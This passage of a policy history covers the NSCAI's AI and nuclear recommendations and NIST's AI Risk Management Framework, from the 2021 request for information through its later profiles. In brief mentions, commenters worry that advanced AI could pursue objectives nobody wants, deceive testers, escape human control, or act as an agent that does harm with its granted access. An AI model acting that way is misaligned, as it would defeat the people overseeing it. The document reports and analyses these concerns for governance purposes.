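- **Talks with rivals.** The United States would raise AI in its existing security dialogue with Russia and set up a similar one with China. These talks might lead to rules for encounters between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, or to "tripwires" that stop an automated escalation until a person approves it.
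- **Standards with allies.** Friendly countries would agree on how to develop, test and use autonomous weapons responsibly.
- **Limits on proliferation.** Researchers would look for ways to stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming advanced weapons. The precedent was a lock that prevents the unauthorised arming of a nuclear weapon, which the United States shared with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. The commission was not sure that AI had an equivalent.

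Several of these ideas came from arms control experts who met the commission's representatives in November 2020. Klare reports that the experts proposed human control of nuclear decisions, the tripwires and the talks with Russia and China, and that the commission adopted all of them in some form. Klare's organisation arranged the meeting and so had an interest in its success, but the commission's recommendations closely match the experts' proposals. GCRI, FLI and CHAI had also asked for human oversight of AI systems that control nuclear weapons, and for better emergency communications with rival governments.

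The commission had asked the Pentagon to put the nuclear commitment in its next Nuclear Posture Review, the document that sets out US nuclear policy. The Pentagon did so in the 2022 review, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not part of that statement. The commission deserves only some of the credit for these statements, since the idea had many supporters and matched existing policy.

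The word "informing" in the 2022 review matters because a rule only about who gives the order would not cover the warnings that lead to it. The commission wanted AI to help with early warning, for instance by comparing data from several sensors to rule out false alarms, which could make an accidental war less likely. But a president with a few minutes to respond to an AI system's warning might have little choice but to trust it.

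### General AI and value alignment

NSCAI discussed AGI in *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, under the heading "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence". It began by observing that AI's abilities had so far been narrow and deep, and fundamentally different from people's.

NSCAI had published a draft of the passage in January 2021. In it, the commission explained that people learn without being given the right answers, carry skills from one task to another and draw on a large store of common sense. Researchers disagreed about whether AI would gain such abilities through a few breakthroughs or through gradual progress on many skills. Either way, more general AI would greatly affect the economy, society and security. The commission judged that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but thought the United States should work towards them.

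The draft passage does not discuss how such systems might go wrong or mention value alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human values and intentions. The final version went further, according to Jon Rodriguez, who commented on it for alignment researchers. He pointed to page 36 of the full report, where the commission acknowledged that AGI could be dangerous and specifically called for research on value alignment. To his knowledge, this was one of the first times a leading government had done so. That description is a little generous, because the commission could only advise the government, but it was still unusual for an official American body to raise the subject in 2021.

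The draft's forecast has held up poorly. AI systems now do much of what the commission listed as distinctively human, including applying skills learned on one task to another. The commission knew its forecasts might be wrong, and noted in the same chapter that few people five years earlier would have predicted programs that write almost like a person.

GCRI, FLI and CHAI had been more careful about timing. They wrote that AGI might arrive "in coming years or decades" and deserved particular attention because of its "tremendous risk and uncertainty". Even they gave AGI only a sentence, in a recommendation that intelligence agencies pay more attention to new technologies in their forecasts. They discussed alignment separately, giving the possibility that AI's objectives might not match human goals as one reason it might fail in a power grid or a nuclear command system.

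The three groups' practical requests would have helped with AGI anyway. They wanted safety and ethics to be well-funded parts of NSF's AI institutes, and a Pentagon research programme at universities on AI safety, security and robustness. The commission's call for research on robustness and explainability partly overlaps with these requests. The commission did not take up their request for an executive order on autonomous weapons, which would have required the State Department to study the effects of possible international rules, including a ban. The groups had also argued that competition between great powers could not be the only focus of national security policy on AI, but it remained the main focus in the final report.

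The final report drew little public discussion among alignment researchers, partly because it was long and very few of its pages dealt with AGI. Some people in the field followed the commission closely, and a few heard about its work early enough to comment before publication, but people who work on policy often discuss it in private. Jeff Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter about AI in China, dismissed the bluster at the start of the report as marketing for a Washington audience but found some smart, moderate ideas further in, citing chapter 7 as an example.

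In January 2025, the commission's successor, SCSP, devoted a memo to AGI (SCSP, 2025). The memo referred to two Beijing research institutes, one of them named for general AI, and to reports that Chinese AI companies were catching up despite American restrictions. The commission's draft passage on AGI, written four years earlier, had not mentioned China.

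## NIST's July 2021 request for information and the AI Risk Management Framework

On 29 July 2021, NIST issued a request for information (RFI) to start work on the risk framework that Congress had ordered in the National AI Initiative Act. Agencies use RFIs to gather evidence and views from the public before drafting something. In the notice (Federal Register, 2021), NIST described the planned AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) as consistent with the NSCAI's recommendations. But NIST was writing for a much wider audience than the commission, and wanted guidance that public and private organisations of any size could use in any industry.

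### What NIST asked

The voluntary framework was meant to help people who design, develop, use or evaluate AI systems manage risks to individuals, organisations and society. When NIST (2021) announced the request, it presented the framework partly as a commercial advantage. Don Graves, the deputy commerce secretary, said it would improve American capabilities "in a very competitive global AI market". Lynne Parker, who ran the National AI Initiative Office, said that developers "need and want to consider risks".

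NIST defined "managing" risks as identifying, assessing, prioritising, responding to and communicating them. An organisation could respond to a risk by avoiding, mitigating, sharing, transferring or accepting it. A bank that found bias in its lending software could scrap the software, fix it, or accept the bias and keep using it. All three would count as managing the risk under this definition, even though the bank's customers would bear most of the harm in the last case.

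The notice listed characteristics of trustworthy AI, including accuracy, safety, privacy, robustness and the mitigation of harmful uses. It also listed the principles of transparency, fairness and accountability. NIST said that defining trustworthiness in ways people could test "remains a work in progress", and asked what it had left out.

The request for information covered twelve topics, including what made AI risks hard to manage, how organisations already handled them, which standards and laws applied, and whether the framework should cover governance matters such as complaints and redress. NIST proposed eight attributes for the framework, including plain language, regular updates and compatibility with different legal systems. It modelled the framework on its earlier ones for cybersecurity and privacy, which list outcomes for organisations to choose from.

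The notice does not mention AGI, loss of human control or catastrophe. NIST came closest when it wrote that AI systems should be "built to align with core values in society" and asked for attention to unanticipated outcomes and misuse. But it invited comments on any relevant topic, so people worried about more extreme risks could raise them.

Commenters initially had three weeks, until 19 August, to respond to the request for information. After several requests for more time, NIST extended the deadline to 15 September in a Federal Register notice, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021). It received 106 responses.

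### What the responses asked for

Some people in AI safety saw the request as a rare opportunity, because NIST's standards influence both government and industry, and they urged one another online to reply. The most thorough of their replies was a joint letter by researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and two other centres at UC Berkeley (2021). The researchers wanted NIST to explain what it meant by risks to society and to include global catastrophic risks, which they described as serious global events that could, for example, cause millions of deaths or trillions of dollars in losses. In the near term, they worried that many critical services might rely on the same general AI model and fail together, or that AI might make nuclear deterrence less stable. In the longer term, they worried that AI systems might become harder to control as they became more capable.

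The Berkeley researchers wanted all of this in the first version of the framework, arguing that decisions made now affect risks later. They also pointed out that the notice was inconsistent, since NIST asked for attention to misuse and secondary uses in one place but mentioned only managing risks for "intended use cases" in another. This matters most for general-purpose models such as GPT-3, which customers can adapt to tasks the developer never considered. They proposed that developers assess how general a system is, and examine the most general ones more closely and over a longer period.

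Englander and Wang (2021), who replied with two colleagues, were blunter. They warned that a very advanced system might satisfy its stated objective in a way that nobody wants, and that people might find out too late. They complained that governments hardly discussed existential risks from AI and that officials often dismissed them as science fiction. They thought races between companies or countries were perhaps the greatest factor in AI risk, because competitors would cut corners if safety turned out to be expensive. They also gave NIST a list of organisations to contact, including Anthropic, which was then a few months old.

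CSET (2021), the Georgetown research centre, made the point about objectives more modestly. It asked NIST to add "specification" to its list of characteristics, meaning that the goal people give a system should match what they intend. Its example was a social media algorithm that keeps users on the site, as instructed, by promoting radicalising content. This was probably the easiest request on alignment for NIST to accept, since it described something that was already happening and didn't require NIST to take a view on AGI.

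The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021), a business lobby, supported a voluntary framework and asked NIST to focus on concrete harms such as unlawful discrimination. It objected to "avoiding" as a response to risk, arguing that no technology can be free of risk. The Chamber seems to have misread the term, which in risk management usually means deciding not to do the risky thing. NIST had listed it as one of five options.

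ITI (2021), a trade association for large technology companies, warned that a prescriptive approach could stifle innovation while many of AI's harms were still unknown. It also pointed out that NIST's successful cybersecurity framework could refer to standards based on decades of experience, while AI had few mature standards. ITI and the Chamber both asked NIST, in almost the same words, to acknowledge that not every AI risk can be measured and to avoid limiting innovation for that reason. Their passages on testing draft policies with companies also match closely, so the two letters should probably count as one opinion on these points.

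If nobody can measure how likely a system is to cause a disaster, that might also be a reason to hold it back.

Civil rights groups wanted rules, and EPIC's *Feedback of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2021) called for fines, compulsory impact assessments and outside audits. It also called on NIST to ban emotion recognition and systems meant to infer people's traits from their bodies. *Comments of Color Of Change* (Rejouis, 2021), submitted for the racial justice organisation, argued that firms should test for bias before they deploy a system and suspend any system that discriminates. It also argued that developers and users should share liability, because each controls something the other does not.

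Rejouis gave the example of a biracial patient with kidney disease. American patients become eligible for a transplant when their kidney function score falls below 20. The patient would have scored 17 if his doctors had entered his race as white, but they entered it as Black and he scored 21. The formula is fairly simple, so the example is less about AI than about automated scoring in general. It shows how a small technical choice can decide whether someone gets treatment, and why the person affected may never find out.

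NIST could not have given these groups most of what they wanted, because it has no power to fine companies or ban products. EPIC's demands make more sense as a case for legislation.

The Partnership on AI (2021), a non-profit whose partners include companies, universities and civil society groups, devoted most of its reply to NIST to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. The database was modeled on records that the aviation and cybersecurity industries keep. According to the Partnership, aviation deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970, partly because of continual investigation of what went wrong.

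The comparison is encouraging, but it makes the database look better than it was. CSET pointed out that the database relied on public information such as news reports, which often leave out the causes of an incident, while in aviation the law requires reporting. CSET and the Berkeley researchers both asked NIST for a standard form that developers could use to report incidents voluntarily. CSET also suggested that the government could build a reporting system and make its use mandatory.

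### From the first drafts to version 1.0

NIST shared the feedback at a workshop from 19 to 21 October 2021 and prepared a draft taxonomy of AI risks for the event (NIST, 2021). It published a concept paper in December 2021 and an initial draft of the framework in March 2022. According to Covington's *NIST Releases Draft AI Risk Management Framework for Public Comment* (2022), NIST asked whether the draft covered AI risks in enough detail and could keep up with the technology. NIST published a second draft in August 2022.

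The same organisations kept replying. UC Berkeley researchers commented at all four stages, and in the last round ITI was still asking for more on what happens after a company deploys an AI system, including how the company retires it. Barrett, who worked on the Berkeley comments, offered to talk to anyone in AI safety or governance who was preparing comments of their own.

This persistence may have had some effect. The initial draft discussed unlikely events with serious consequences, and the Future of Life Institute praised NIST for this. GovAI, a research centre in Oxford, still wanted more emphasis on catastrophic risks to society and a new guiding principle on alignment with human values.

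The most detailed proposal came from Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*. They tried to turn a general concern about catastrophe into steps developers could follow. Developers would look for possible misuses and unintended uses of a system, check it for factors that could lead to catastrophe, identify harms to human rights, and report what they found. The paper also proposed a later, separate supplement on general-purpose AI.

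Version 1.0 of the framework, which NIST released in January 2023, divides risk management into four functions. Suppose a bank wants to use AI to decide on loans. Under "govern", the bank settles who is responsible for the system and who can stop the project. Under "map", it works out what the system is for, whom it could harm and how people might use it in unintended ways. Under "measure", it tests the system, for instance by checking whether error rates differ among groups of applicants. Under "manage", it decides whether to go ahead, what to do about the risks it found, and how to switch the system off if it doesn't work as intended. Governing continues throughout, and the bank is supposed to repeat the other three functions as the system and its uses change.

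The functions break down into 72 more specific outcomes. NIST set no pass mark for them and let each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

| Request in 2021 | Who made it | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge risks that nobody can measure | ITI, U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Yes; organisations should document them |
| Stop listing "avoiding" as a response to risk | U.S. Chamber of Commerce | No; it is still an option |
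| Look beyond intended uses | UC Berkeley | Yes |
| Cover catastrophic risks | UC Berkeley, Englander and Wang | Briefly |
| Add "specification" as a characteristic | CSET | No |
| Provide a standard form for reporting incidents | CSET, UC Berkeley | No, but organisations should track and communicate incidents |
| Fines and bans | EPIC | No |

In a short passage on catastrophe, NIST wrote that if a system presents unacceptable risks, such as where "catastrophic risks are present", developers should safely stop developing and deploying it until they can manage those risks. This is close to the Berkeley researchers' request in 2021 that organisations consider avoiding such systems entirely. But NIST did not include the catastrophic-risk factors that Barrett and colleagues wanted developers to check for, so the framework gives developers little help in recognising when to stop.

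Version 1.0 does not discuss AGI. It defines AI as a system that works towards "a given set of objectives", whereas the National AI Initiative Act specified objectives defined by humans. The new definition leaves room for systems that pursue objectives humans did not define, though one missing word is weak evidence that NIST intended this.

### Whether voluntary guidance is enough

A voluntary framework is quick to produce. NIST took 18 months from its first request to version 1.0, but the binding AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 did not become law until 2024. Voluntary guidance can also be much broader, because the same suggestions can apply to hospitals, banks and software companies, while a legal rule must specify exactly who has to do what. Companies may speak more frankly about their problems to an agency that cannot punish them. In 2021 NIST also had few good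 tests to turn into requirements, as both NIST and ITI acknowledged.

Voluntary guidance works best on organisations that already want to be careful. A company that would lose customers to a faster rival has a reason to skip the expensive parts, as Englander and Wang feared. They also noted that organisations often adopt principles that end up as little more than publicity. In a table sent with the Berkeley letter, Barrett, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) cited an argument that the approach of NIST's privacy framework might be too weak for AI, because AI systems can injure people or violate fundamental values. They suggested adding audits, and certification before anyone uses AI in high-risk settings.

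The framework works well for the bank, which knows what its system is for and who will apply for loans. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the developer doesn't know all the ways people will use it. ITI was right that the same algorithm can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, which is a good reason to assess risks where people use a system. But as CSET explained, some risks come from the underlying model and carry over to every product built on it. A customer can't do much about those risks and may not even be able to detect them.

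NIST has written that the framework's success "depends upon its widespread use", above a page of statements from supporters, including the software company Workday. These statements are evidence that companies like the framework, but much weaker evidence that companies have rejected or changed risky systems because of it, which one would need to know to judge its effect.

On balance, the framework was a sensible first step for ordinary uses of AI, where a company's interests often align with its customers' and existing law can address some of the conflicts. The case for it is much weaker for catastrophic risks, because a company that causes a catastrophe would suffer only a small part of the harm. Its tolerance for risk is therefore a poor guide to what everyone else should accept.

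### Generative AI, agents and a new administration

ChatGPT came out two months before version 1.0 of the framework, which soon needed a supplement on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content. In October 2023, President Biden ordered NIST to write one. NIST (2024) posted a draft on 29 April 2024, and commenters included Amazon, the American Bankers Association and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The final version, the Generative AI Profile, came out that July. It suggests more than 200 actions and covers twelve risks, including false statements presented confidently, leaks of private data, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

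The profile met part of the Berkeley researchers' request for guidance on general-purpose AI. Version 1.0 has no concrete example of a catastrophic risk, but the profile includes one, weapons. It was still a supplement to a voluntary framework, and it covered misuse by people much more fully than systems that might escape human control.

In November 2023 the Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST, which gave the agency a body that could examine models itself. In 2021 NIST had only asked organisations to assess their own systems. The institute drafted guidance for developers on preventing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. In August 2024 it also reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their new models before and after release. Like the risk framework, these agreements were voluntary, so the institute depended on the companies' cooperation.

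In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". The Commerce Department described the centre as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing AI. CAISI kept much of the institute's technical work and remained responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It also had to evaluate foreign AI systems, which brought NIST closer to the NSCAI's concern with China.

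The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to revise the framework by removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These subjects are a small part of version 1.0, although one of its categories concerns the diversity of the people who manage AI risks. Misinformation is more prominent in the Generative AI Profile. Removing these references would leave the four functions intact but undo some of what the civil rights groups had gained. The order also exposed a weakness of guidance based on consensus, because a new administration could tell NIST to change what counts as an AI risk even though the agency had spent 18 months consulting the public on that question.

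Such changes matter more now that state laws refer to NIST's guidance. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of the Generative AI Profile or a similar framework. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, also offered legal protection to companies that followed the framework, though the state later postponed the law. These laws give companies a much stronger reason to use NIST's guidance than NIST could give them alone. Because the Texas law refers to the latest version, federal officials who edit the profile also change what a company must do to use the defence.

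In early 2026, CAISI asked the public how to secure AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reviewed the filings and found that respondents cited the AI RMF alongside several cybersecurity standards. Princeton researchers argued that agents in critical infrastructure would have to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, and said that agents fell short of this. Anthropic and Microsoft pointed out that the government's definitions of a security incident do not fit cases where an agent does harm with a system it has permission to use.

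Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked for a public database of AI vulnerabilities. It would be modelled on the cybersecurity catalogue that the Partnership on AI had recommended to NIST as an example in 2021.
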